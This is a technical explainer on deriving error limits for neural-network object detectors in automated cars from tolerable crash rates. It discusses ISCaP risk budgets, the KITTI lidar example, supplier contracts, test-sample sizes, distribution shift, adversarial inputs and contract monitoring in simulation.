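The backward steps end at the detector's output, because nobody can specify which images make the network miss the stopped car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead treat the sensor and detector together as a source of random errors and use tests to estimate how often those errors match the hazardous pattern.

The authors depart here from ISO 21448, which calls for identifying the triggering conditions behind each hazardous behaviour, in this case why the network missed the car. They consider this often infeasible. A network may miss an object because of its surroundings, or because of image noise that no one can describe. To prove the cause, engineers would need a second image that differs from the first only in the suspected condition, which may be impossible to produce.

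They also argue that assurance does not require knowing the cause. Engineers can instead divide the operating conditions into classes, for example by vehicle type, weather and road layout, and measure the rate of hazardous sequences in each. Knowing the cause would still help them improve the detector, and lists of common triggering conditions can guide the choice of classes and test data. The argument is convincing only if the classes cover the conditions the car will meet, since a measured rate does not apply to conditions missing from the test data.

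The derivation also needs a network output whose meaning people can specify, such as "there is an object 40 metres ahead". Some driving systems built mainly from neural networks pass on numbers without such a meaning, so the method does not apply to them. Where such an output exists, the analysis gives the detector's developers a precise description of the error sequences they have to keep rare. The permitted rate of these sequences follows from the crash rate allowed for the whole car.

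## How does a tolerable crash rate become an error limit for one component?

A tolerable crash rate applies to the whole car and counts crashes per hour or per kilometre. The team that trains the detector needs a limit on something it can test, such as the proportion of approaches in which the detector misses the stopped car in 14 or more frames. Safety cases for automated cars have often left out the steps that connect the two. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, cite a published template with two sample claims. One allows a car at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other gives a detector a success rate of 87% on images that contain traffic lights. The template does not explain how the second figure affects the first.

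Salay and colleagues developed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) to supply the steps between a tolerable crash rate and an error limit for one component. The argument starts from the highest acceptable probability of a crash caused by perception errors and divides it until only measurable quantities remain. Every division uses probability arithmetic, so judgement is needed only at the end, where statistics or test results have to support the individual numbers.

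### How much risk may the whole car cause?

Czarnecki and Kuwajima name three principles for setting the total, which engineers also use for railways:

- GAMAB (French for "overall at least as good"): the new system must be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use.
- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"): developers reduce the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
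- MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality"): the system may add only a small fraction to the natural death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest.

GAMAB needs a benchmark, and human drivers are the obvious one. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) cites US statistics with fewer than one reported injury per million vehicle miles, which is about 40,000 hours of driving at 40 km/h. That injury rate covers all causes, so the rate allowed for one kind of perception error in one scenario has to be much lower.

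A fatal crash should have a stricter limit than a light bump, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima repeat the whole division for each level of severity. In the braking example, this gives the detector several limits. The strictest applies to the long sequences of misses that can cause life-threatening injuries.

### Dividing the budget among hazards

The total is a risk budget, which engineers divide among the hazards that perception errors can cause. If B is the budget for a perception component, the shares must satisfy

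B ≥ r + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ.

Each b is the share allotted to one hazard, such as failing to brake for a stopped car, or turning left in front of an oncoming car that the detector has missed or put in the wrong place for several frames. The residual r is the share reserved for hazards that nobody listed.

The shares add up exactly if no crash belongs to two hazards. When two hazards can occur in the same drive, Salay and colleagues treat the overlap as a separate hazard. Otherwise, the sum would count some crashes twice, making the budget stricter than necessary but still safe.

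The residual r is hard to support with evidence because it concerns what the analysis has overlooked. Salay and colleagues suggest using a catalogue of pre-crash situations from the US road safety agency NHTSA. The catalogue covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and the other 0.6% could serve as a basis for r. This is reasonable only if unreported crashes can be ignored and automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. The second condition is doubtful because a neural network may fail to recognise an oddly shaped trailer in full daylight that few human drivers would overlook.

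### Three factors for each hazard

For each hazard, the probability of a crash is a product of three factors:

crash rate given the error pattern × rate of the pattern in the scenario × exposure.

The scenario could be an approach to a stopped car. The pattern is the hazardous error pattern from the backward analysis. Engineers find an upper bound for each factor, and the product of these bounds must not exceed the hazard's share b.

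Exposure is how often the car encounters the scenario. Engineers can estimate it from traffic data, and they need it anyway for the hazard analysis of the whole car. It normally stays the same when developers replace the detector. An exception is a car that avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there.

The crash rate given the pattern is the proportion of approaches containing the pattern that end in a crash. To estimate it, engineers can simulate random approaches, inject random error sequences from the pattern and count the crashes. They can also set this factor to 1, which assumes that every sequence in the pattern causes a crash and so never understates the risk.

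The rate of the pattern is the factor that depends on the detector, so improvements to the detector show up here.

The product leaves out any crash caused by a sequence outside the pattern. ISCaP therefore includes a separate claim that the pattern contains every error sequence that can lead to a crash in the scenario. The backward analysis is the main evidence for this claim. Engineers can also check the claim by simulating random approaches and confirming that a sequence from the pattern preceded each crash caused by misperception.

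### From sequences to single frames

A good detector seldom produces a dangerous sequence, so its rate is hard to measure directly. ISCaP breaks it down in two further steps.

The first step separates the viewing conditions, such as rain, low sun or the colour of the car ahead. These make misses more or less likely without changing how the car has to drive. If mⱼ is the rate of the pattern under viewing condition j, and wⱼ is the share of approaches that take place under this condition, then

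rate of the pattern = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

Engineers can list the conditions using CV-HAZOP, a version of the guide-word technique for computer vision. They can get the frequency of rain from weather services and the frequency of car colours and shapes from sales statistics. These frequencies vary by region, and they must also match the scenario. For example, heavy rain is more common among approaches on slippery roads than among approaches in general.

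The second step links the rate of the pattern to the rate of single-frame misses, which engineers can measure with ordinary test data. The formula can differ between viewing conditions. For example, rain may disturb each laser scan independently of the last, whereas a car with an unusually reflective surface stays hard to detect in every frame.

The breakdown ends with a set of test scores, each counting only the errors that matter for one hazard under one viewing condition. For the stopped car, the score is the proportion of frames in which the detector misses the vehicle directly ahead. Missing a cyclist on the other side of the road does not affect this score. The paper's formula for the score is misprinted and counts the frames outside the error pattern, which would give the worst detector the lowest error score. The results show that Salay and colleagues correctly counted the frames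 inside the pattern.

After retraining a detector, developers only have to measure these scores again. The scenarios, patterns and test data stay the same, and developers can calculate the higher-level bounds from the new scores.

### A lidar detector on the streets of Karlsruhe

Salay and colleagues apply the template to PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar (laser scanner) data. The test data come from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. The operational design domain is a small city in summer, in daylight and clear weather, which matches the recordings.

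The car drives at up to 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s, and processes ten frames a second. It brakes at 2.01 m/s² in normal operation and at no more than 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. This leaves much less braking in reserve than in the example with 1 and 8 m/s², so a much shorter interruption is dangerous. A physical model combined with simulation gives 0.48 seconds, or five frames, as the shortest dangerous interruption. The tracker loses an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 5 + 9 = 14 missed frames. Normal braking from full speed takes 5.5 seconds, so an approach has at most 55 frames. The hazardous error pattern is therefore 14 or more misses, consecutive or not, in at most 55 frames.

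The threshold of 14 applies if the tracker has already picked up the stopped car when the approach begins. If the tracker has not, 12 misses at the start are enough to cause a crash, because a car that starts braking 1.2 seconds late from full speed cannot stop in time.

Salay and colleagues distinguish ordinary scenes from crowded ones, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres. They tested the detector on frames with a car ahead, whether stopped or moving, and calculated an upper bound for each miss rate from a 99% confidence interval. To link single frames to sequences, they assumed that misses are independent. If p is the probability of a miss in one frame, then

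P(14 or more misses) ≤ Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The paper first prints a similar sum that starts at 1, which is a misprint. It would give the probability of at least one miss, which is about 98% for p = 0.067.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
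| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Resulting bound on the pattern rate | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of approaches | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total pattern rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues set the crash rate given the pattern to 1. For the exposure, they assume an intersection every 500 metres with a stopped car at each one. At full speed the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends such an approach, which gives an exposure of 0.0022. The result is

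1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

An hour of driving contains 36,000 frames, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one crash in roughly 126 hours. At 40 km/h, the car would cover about 5,000 kilometres in that time. The figure excludes all other hazards because Salay and colleagues analysed only one and left the residual open.

Crowded scenes account for nearly nine tenths of the bound on the pattern rate, although the detector missed a smaller proportion of cars in them than in ordinary scenes. This is because the sample of crowded scenes is small. Three misses in 67 frames (4.5%) give a wide confidence interval, and the binomial formula greatly magnifies the difference between 0.067 and 0.110.

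Even 0.110 is probably too low as an upper bound. Salay and colleagues had only three missed cars, which is too little evidence for a claim about crash rates. They also calculated the interval with the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for so few misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence level gives an upper bound of about 0.154. With that value, the bound on the pattern rate in crowded scenes rises to almost 4%, and the overall bound rises to about one crash in eight hours.

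Two other simplifications bias the result in opposite directions. The plain count of misses is very strict. If misses were independent with p = 0.067, a run of 14 consecutive misses would occur in only about one approach in 10¹⁵, whereas the count registers a failure in one approach in 87,000. The assumption of independence is lenient and, according to the paper, invalid for unusual-looking cars. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so the figure of 126 hours is neither a safe upper bound nor a realistic estimate.

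### Proving a car safe and proving it unsafe

Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not assume independence when they argue that a car is safe. Their example is a car with an automatic braking system, driving at constant speed along a straight road where stationary objects occasionally appear. The system repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest object. As soon as one estimate falls below a threshold, it brakes as hard as the road allows until the car stops.

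The threshold leaves a buffer before the last point at which braking can prevent a collision. The system makes at least k distance estimates while the car crosses this buffer. One sufficiently low estimate is enough to stop the car, so a collision requires all k of them to be too high. An event that requires k errors can't be more likely than any one of those errors. This gives

P(collision with an object) ≤ the smallest of the k error probabilities.

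The inequality holds however the errors depend on each other. It leads to a condition on the component that is sufficient for the whole car to meet its target.

Suppose the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. Road statistics show fewer than one object per 100 km, and tests show that the last estimate in the buffer is too high in fewer than one case in 1,000. The expected number of collisions per kilometre is then below 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵, so the car meets its target. Engineers can take the road statistics and the sensor tests from different sources and reuse each of them. For example, a cruise control system with the same camera could use the same bound for distance errors.

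Both bounds are estimated from data, so either could be wrong. If the bound on objects is wrong with probability at most α₁ and the bound on errors with probability at most α₂, both are correct with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). Two bounds with 95% confidence therefore support a conclusion with 90% confidence. The KITTI example combines three intervals with 99% confidence, one for the share of crowded scenes and two for the miss rates. By the same rule, the combined result would have 97% confidence if each interval is accurate. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that their template needs a more systematic treatment of confidence.

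A car that fails a sufficient condition for safety may still be safe, because the condition assumes the worst about everything that is unknown. To show that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues make favourable assumptions instead. They give the system one extra estimate and treat the errors as independent. Independence is favourable because errors that come in runs make it more likely that all the estimates fail. If q is the smallest of the error probabilities, the probability of a collision is at least qᵏ⁺¹. If this lower bound exceeds the car's target, the car fails a necessary condition for safety, and a stricter analysis would also find it unsafe.

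Suppose a system makes four estimates for each object, on a road with one object per 100 km. If each estimate has a 20% probability of being too high, the collision rate is at least 0.01 × 0.2⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per kilometre, which exceeds the target of 10⁻⁵. If the probability is 10%, the collision rate is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ per kilometre. The target falls within this range, so these figures are not enough to determine whether the car is safe.

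Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume independence only to prove a car unsafe, whereas Salay and colleagues assume it to argue that a car is safe. The KITTI detector's miss rate of 0.067 means an average of 3.7 misses in the 55 frames of an approach. If the misses came in groups of 14, up to 26% of approaches could contain the dangerous pattern, compared with one in 87,000 if misses are independent. A limit on single frames can therefore replace a limit on sequences only if there is evidence of how misses depend on each other.

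Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a deliberately simple braking example. They treat unnecessary braking as harmless, include no tracker, and assume that a single correct estimate makes the car brake until it stops. Their bound therefore doesn't directly apply to a car that releases the brakes whenever the obstacle disappears from the planner's input.

### From a budget to a contract

The same arithmetic can run forwards, from a budget to a limit. As an illustration, take an invented budget of 10⁻⁷ crashes an hour for missed detections of a stopped car, and the car from the KITTI example. At 40 km/h, with a stopped car every 500 metres, it makes 80 approaches an hour. If every sequence in the hazardous pattern counts as a crash, the detector may produce one in at most

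10⁻⁷ / 80 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of all approaches,

or one approach in 800 million.

If misses were independent, the binomial formula would turn this into a limit slightly below 3.16% per frame. A contract has to round this down to 3.1%, which gives 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ crashes an hour, because a limit of 3.2% would allow 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and exceed the budget.

Cutting the miss rate per frame from 6.7% to 3.1% makes the pattern more than 10,000 times rarer, because 14 misses have to coincide. The requirement is still harder to meet than this suggests. If a few cars in a million look so unusual that the detector misses them in every frame, they alone push the rate of the pattern above the limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, even though they hardly change the average miss rate.

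Written out in full, the contract for the detector could read as follows:

- Conditions: The car drives in a small city, in summer, in daylight and clear weather, at no more than 40 km/h. It makes at most 80 approaches to a stopped car per hour. At the start of each approach, at least 34.7 metres from the stopped car at full speed, the tracker has already picked the car up. The tracker bridges up to nine consecutive misses, the brakes can deliver 2.86 m/s², and the planner receives correct speeds and distances. The detector processes ten frames a second.
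- Hazardous error pattern: The detector misses the stopped car in 14 or more frames of one approach, consecutive or not. An approach has at most 55 frames.
- Error limit: The pattern occurs in at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of approaches. A miss rate of at most 3.1% per frame is sufficient only if separate evidence shows that misses are independent under these conditions.
- Confidence: The upper end of a 99% confidence interval lies below the limit. The data are a representative sample of approaches under the stated conditions, and crowded scenes meet the same limit as ordinary ones.

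Other teams must ensure that the tracker, the brakes and the choice of roads meet the conditions. If the car passes a stopped vehicle every 250 metres instead of every 500, it makes 160 approaches an hour and uses twice its budget, even though the detector still meets the error limit in its contract.

### What if a component exceeds its limit?

The KITTI detector falls far short of this contract. Its published bound of 0.008 crashes an hour is about 80,000 times the invented budget. The same numbers give the gains from the possible remedies if misses are independent. The gains are smaller if misses come in runs.

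The cheapest remedy is to test more. If the detector still missed 4.5% of the cars in a sample of 1,479 crowded frames, the upper bound for crowded scenes would fall from 0.110 to 0.059, and the bound for the whole system would fall from 0.008 to 0.0009 crashes an hour. The car would be no safer, because more testing only reduces the developers' uncertainty about it.

Improving the detector reduces the actual risk. Here, the upper bound on its miss rate would have to fall to about 3.1% in both kinds of scene. The measured rate would have to be even lower, because the bound includes a margin for sampling error. ISCaP shows which hazard and viewing condition contribute most to the risk, and therefore where better training data would help most.

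Developers can also leave the detector as it is and make the planner more tolerant of missed detections. In the example, the car accelerates at up to 3.02 m/s² when the obstacle disappears from the planner's input. If the car briefly held its speed instead, the shortest dangerous interruption would be 1.09 seconds rather than 0.48, according to the formula from the earlier braking analysis. That is 11 frames rather than 5, so the threshold would rise from 14 misses to 20. With the published bounds on the miss rates, the bound on crashes would fall from 0.008 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, more than 3,000 times lower. Using the larger sample of crowded scenes as well would lower it to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is within the budget.

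The drawback is that the car would hesitate whenever the vehicle ahead really did leave the lane. The contract must also include the new behaviour, because the detector's developers can rely on the threshold of 20 only while the planner holds the car's speed.

Narrowing the operational design domain to exclude crowded scenes would also lower the bound to about 0.0009 crashes an hour, much the same as with more test data. But the car would need advance information about which streets are crowded. It couldn't count the objects around it, because the count would depend on the detector whose weakness the restriction is meant to avoid.

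Finally, engineers can move part of the budget from one hazard to another, since only the sum of the shares has to stay below the total. If the detector uses a tenth of its share for merging vehicles, most of the rest is available for stopped cars. This can be enough when a component's error rate is two or three times its limit, but not when it is 80,000 times its limit, unless the other shares were far too generous.

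## How is a component tested against its limit, and does the result hold on the road?

The company that trains a detector often has no access to the car that will use it. With a contract, this supplier can test the detector against a stated limit, while the integrator, usually the car maker, checks the rest of the car assuming the detector meets that limit. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider this an advantage in automotive supply chains. They add that testing a component separately can be more thorough for the same budget.

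### Who tests what

The supplier needs sensor data from approaches to a stopped car, labels that give the car's true position, and a program that counts the misses. The test requires no tracker, planner or brakes.

The integrator can test the car without the neural network by replacing the detector's output with chosen error sequences. It has to show that no sequence outside the hazardous error pattern leads to a crash, and that the car meets the conditions in the contract, such as having a tracker that can follow an object through nine missed detections. Czarnecki and Kuwajima ran their simulator test this way, intercepting the messages between the detector and the tracker.

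Without a contract, the integrator would have to test the driving software as a whole. Czarnecki and Kuwajima distinguish three kinds of automated search for this. Falsification looks for any input that causes hazardous behaviour, and most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable such input. Failure probability estimation calculates how often hazardous behaviour occurs, so it is the most useful of the three for estimating risk. But its result applies to one combination of components, and a change to any of them puts it in doubt.

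With a contract, retraining the detector reopens only the supplier's claims, such as the miss rates in the safety case of Salay and colleagues.

Repeated retraining and testing, however, makes it more likely that a version that exceeds the limit will pass by luck. Suppose a supplier trains 20 versions, all slightly worse than the limit allows, and tests each on new data at 95% confidence. Each version has a nearly 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The supplier can correct for this by testing each version at 99.75% confidence, which roughly doubles the number of failure-free trials needed. If the developers have also used the test results to decide how to retrain, they need new test data.

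### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, calls a component developed without a particular vehicle in mind a "safety element out of context". The supplier has to assume which safety requirements the component must meet and what the system around it will look like. The integrator must then establish that these assumptions hold in the actual car.

Writing before the 2018 edition, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues found in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the standard listed the information needed for integration but offered no guidance on recording and checking the assumptions. They use strong contracts for properties that must hold wherever the component is used, and weak contracts for behaviour that depends on the use. For the detector, a strong contract could require a sensor that delivers ten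 frames a second. Separate weak contracts could limit misses in clear weather and in rain, and a car that never drives in rain would need only the one for clear weather. Šljivo and colleagues demonstrated the method on software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines.

According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, ISO 26262 does not adequately cover the performance limits of neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with these limits at the level of the AI component. ISO can publish a PAS (publicly available specification) with less agreement than a full international standard requires.

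According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle and link each one to requirements for the data. They must test the AI system by itself and again as part of the larger system. After release they must monitor it, and any modified version needs new approval before it goes back into operation. In February 2026, Abbaspour and colleagues used the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800, which they describe as a complement to the other two.

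With a contract, the integrator may not have to redo its analysis when the supplier retrains a detector, but the retrained detector still needs new approval before the supplier can send it to cars already on the road.

### How many trials does a limit need?

Suppose a detector fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. If np = 3, this probability is about 5%. A supplier that has seen no failure in n trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this approximation simple and very accurate for large n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

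The standard formula for a confidence interval fails when a test finds no errors. Salay and colleagues calculate their upper bound as

m + 2.58 √(m(1 − m)/N),

where m is the measured miss rate and N the number of frames. If m is zero, the bound is zero too, however few frames the supplier has tested. The 99% version of the rule gives a more sensible answer. After 67 frames without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6.9%.

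The rule also shows why driving alone cannot prove that a very safe car is safe. To support a limit of 10⁻⁷ crashes an hour, the car would have to drive 3 × 10⁷ hours without a crash. Driving day and night, one car would need about 3,400 years, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would need about 3.4 years. If the developers change the software during this time, they have to start again or show that the change did no harm.

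*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the classic case against such tests. Its example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

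They also rejected the shortcut of extrapolating from the improvement developers achieve by removing bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time. A falling miss rate over successive versions of a detector is no better evidence, because nobody knows whether the trend continues at rates too low to measure.

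IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at its most demanding safety level. But it also includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

A limit on single frames needs a much smaller test. The example contract for the small-city car turned a budget of 10⁻⁷ crashes an hour into these limits:

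| Claim | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 10⁻⁷ crashes an hour | 30 million hours of driving |
| The hazardous pattern occurs in at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of approaches | 2.4 billion approaches |
| The detector misses the car in at most 3.1% of frames | 97 frames |

A real detector will miss some frames during the test, so the supplier needs more than 97 frames. If the detector misses 2% of them, the supplier needs about 1,600 frames for the upper end of the exact binomial 99% interval to fall below 3.1%. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so each frame should come from a different approach. At 80 approaches an hour, the supplier can collect the frames in about 20 hours of driving.

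The table also shows that limiting the hazardous pattern instead of crashes saves no trials, because 2.4 billion approaches at 80 an hour take exactly 30 million hours. The supplier can leave out the driving between approaches, which reduces every 45 seconds of driving to 5.5 seconds of data, but that still leaves 3.7 million hours. The test becomes small only when the supplier infers the rate of 14 misses from the rate of single misses. This inference assumes that misses are independent, so it fails when errors come in runs.

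Designers of software for aircraft and nuclear plants had hoped to reach very low failure rates by running several separately written programs side by side, assuming the programs would fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak. A car maker that accepts the 20-hour test relies on a similar assumption about successive frames.

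### Why the contract states a confidence

Two suppliers can each report that their detector missed nothing in testing, even if one tested 100 frames and the other 10,000. With 95% confidence, the first can claim a miss rate of at most 3%, and the second at most 0.03%. An integrator who receives only the measured rate of zero cannot tell which upper bound applies.

Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context*, therefore include the confidence in the contract. They studied driverless factory vehicles that must stop before entering a danger zone. Their contracts have the form "if a condition holds, the component provides a property with a given confidence". In their example, if the temperature is above −20 °C, a pressure sensor delivers values accurate to 0.1% with 99% confidence.

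The case for including the confidence is strongest when the integrator buys the component ready-made. The supplier knows the sensor's properties but not the factory, so it can say little about the safety of the whole operation. The integrator often has little control over how the supplier designs or changes the product. Hodge and colleagues note that the confidence in such products may be quite low, and an integrator who knows this can add a safety margin or a second sensor.

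A percentage in a contract may be a rate or a confidence level, and the two are easy to confuse. The factory's positioning system reportedly gives 98% of positions with an error of less than 30 centimetres. This is a rate, which describes how often the system is right but not how much evidence supports the figure. Hodge and colleagues placed a 30-centimetre buffer around the danger zone, but at the reported rate, one position in 50 is off by at least that much. A contract for a neural network needs both a rate and a confidence level, for example a miss rate of at most 3.1%, supported at 99% confidence.

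### When the road differs from the test data

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in the sample, but it assumes the sample comes from the same conditions the vehicle will drive in. If the supplier tests only in summer, more summer data will narrow the interval but provide no evidence about snow.

The simplest kind of change is a different mix of known conditions. If the supplier has tested each condition separately, the integrator can recalculate the overall rate with the new proportions. In the KITTI example, raising the share of crowded scenes to 30% would make the bound on dangerous sequences about six times higher with the same detector.

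A stricter contract requires the detector to meet the limit in every class of conditions. The detector then meets the limit for any combination of classes, so the mix of conditions need not be known. But this worst-case bound needs more test data. Suppose a supplier tests 100 frames in each of ten classes and finds no misses. Each class has an upper bound of 3%, so the supplier can guarantee only 3% for an unknown mix. For the mix in the test, the same 1,000 frames support a bound of 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a related effect, in which combining several bounds from the rule of three gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5% level suggests.

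Conditions that the test data leave out altogether are a bigger problem. Let ε be the rate of the hazardous pattern under the tested conditions, and let δ be the share of approaches that take place under conditions missing from the tests. The detector might fail in all of these, so the only guaranteed bound is

(1 − δ)ε + δ.

If ε is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ and one approach in a million is of an untested kind, the bound is about 800 times the limit. The supplier would need to know the share of untested kinds of approach to within about one in a billion, and no list of weather types and vehicle shapes is that complete.

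Engineers can add a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs and makes the car slow down or hand over control. If the monitor catches a share c of the untested cases, the last term falls from δ to δ(1 − c). In the example, the monitor would have to miss no more than one unfamiliar case in 800, even if the detector never failed under familiar conditions. By the rule of three, showing this would take 2,400 unfamiliar scenes without a miss. Those scenes would also have to represent the unfamiliar situations the car will meet later, which engineers cannot know in advance. A monitor can therefore reduce the risk, but it does not support a specific figure for the contract.

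The car must also detect when it leaves its operational design domain. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If a similar road runs close to the motorway, the perception system may mistake one for the other and offer the feature where it does not work. Because the driver remains responsible, a conventional analysis under ISO 26262 rated this hazard QM (quality management), which calls for no special safety measures. The analysis under ISO 21448 found that the error could cause severe injuries and required further risk assessment.

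The proposed remedy combines satellite positioning, camera and radar to calculate, at least five times a second, a confidence score that the car is still in the permitted area. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. These figures are presented as a proof of concept, not as test results.

Such figures can easily conflict. Another of their requirements demands at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, a system makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% limit would allow 1,800 false ones. The second limit is 1,800 times as strict, and an engineer who tested only the percentage could approve a system that falls far short of it.

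### When the planner changes what the detector sees

The supplier's test data come from cars that drive in a particular way. A different planner changes the car's speeds and distances, and therefore the images the detector receives. Safety teams can overlook this because the detector and its contract stay the same.

Suppose a detector misses a stopped car in 8% of frames when it is more than 20 metres away and in 1% of frames when it is closer. The small-city car approaches at 40 km/h, brakes at 2.01 m/s² and stops 4 metres behind the obstacle. It spends 28% of the approach beyond 20 metres, so the average miss rate is 2.9%, which is within the limit of 3.1%. If the integrator then installs a gentler planner that brakes at 1 m/s², the car starts braking earlier and spends 49% of the approach beyond 20 metres. The average miss rate rises to 4.4%, so the unchanged detector now exceeds the limit.

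The gentler planner does not necessarily make the car more dangerous, because it leaves more braking in reserve and so lets the car tolerate a longer interruption. But an approach now lasts 111 frames instead of 55, and the integrator has to derive the hazardous pattern and the limit again before anyone can tell whether the detector is good enough.

The detector can also influence its own inputs. If a new version reports fewer false obstacles, the car brakes less often and meets the next stopped car at a different speed. Salay and colleagues allow for this in their notation by making the probability of each frame depend on the detector, but they use the same test sets for every detector. They also include frames with moving cars ahead, reasoning that the detector's performance in a single frame does not depend on whether the car ahead is moving. But the distance to the car ahead may differ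 between frames with moving cars and frames with stopped ones, and distance can matter a great deal, as the example shows.

A limit for each range of distances solves part of the problem. If the detector misses at most 3.1% of frames in every range, the average stays within 3.1% for every planner. The detector in the example would fail this test, even though the original car could use it. Recorded data can show that a detector meets such a limit if every range contains enough frames. The integrator has to run the detector and planner together, in simulation or on the road, to find out which situations a new planner gets the car into.

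### When someone chooses the inputs

An error limit describes how often a hazardous pattern occurs when nobody is trying to cause it. An attacker looks for the rare inputs that make the detector fail and produces them on purpose, so the average over ordinary approaches gives no protection against an attack.

Suppose a quarter of attacks make the detector miss a stopped car for long enough. The overall rate would then stay below 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ only if attackers targeted fewer than one approach in 200 million. The integrator cannot enforce this limit, and past attack rates are a poor guide because attackers repeat whatever works. The 2025 tests described earlier showed that attacking a laser scanner to hide the vehicle ahead can cause a collision.

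A contract against attacks would therefore need a worst-case guarantee. It could state, for example, that no pattern up to a certain size, attached anywhere on the stopped car, makes the detector miss the car in 14 or more frames of an approach. The evidence would have to cover every such pattern, including untested ones.

Existing methods cannot yet prove that detectors for camera images or laser scans stay within their limits. *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2024) reviews several attempts to prove properties of driving systems that contain neural networks. Some prove that small changes to a network's input do not change its output much, but a requirement such as "the car does not crash" is often difficult to translate into such a property. Others replace the sensor with a simplified mathematical model,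 which becomes impractical when the sensor delivers as much data as a camera.

The falsification methods mentioned earlier can simulate an attacker, because they search for inputs that cause hazardous behaviour. Any such input gives the developers a specific weakness to repair, but even if the search finds none, a more skilful attacker may still succeed.

Making the rest of the car more tolerant is more promising. If the car holds its speed when an obstacle disappears, an attacker has to hide the obstacle for longer, and the integrator can calculate how much longer without knowing how the attack works.

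### Monitoring the contract

These problems would matter less if the car could notice a broken contract in time. Goyal and colleagues tested how well contracts reveal the causes of crashes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. InterFuser, an AI agent from CARLA's public leaderboard, drove the automated car. It was supposed to stay in the middle lane of a three-lane highway while two other cars changed speed and lane around it. A program generated 144 traffic scenarios, and the researchers ran each in two kinds of weather, for a total of 288 runs.

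They wrote a contract for each component in temporal logic:

- The perception component must estimate the positions of the other cars with an error of no more than 2 metres, place them in the right lane, and not report a car ahead as being behind.
- The control component must brake whenever the estimated distance to the car ahead is no more than the braking distance plus 1 metre.
- The whole car must brake whenever the true distance is that short.

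The researchers first proved that the component contracts together imply the contract for the whole car, then compared the contracts with recordings of the simulated drives. The control component often broke its contract, so they divided it into a planner, which calculates how far the car can safely drive, and a decision part, which operates the brakes.

The car crashed in 62 of the 288 runs. For each crash, Goyal and colleagues examined the final period in which the car was continuously in danger:

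| Contract | Runs with a violation (of 288) | Violations in the final period before a crash (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole car | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |
| – planner | 123 | 50 |
| – decision part | 105 | 45 |

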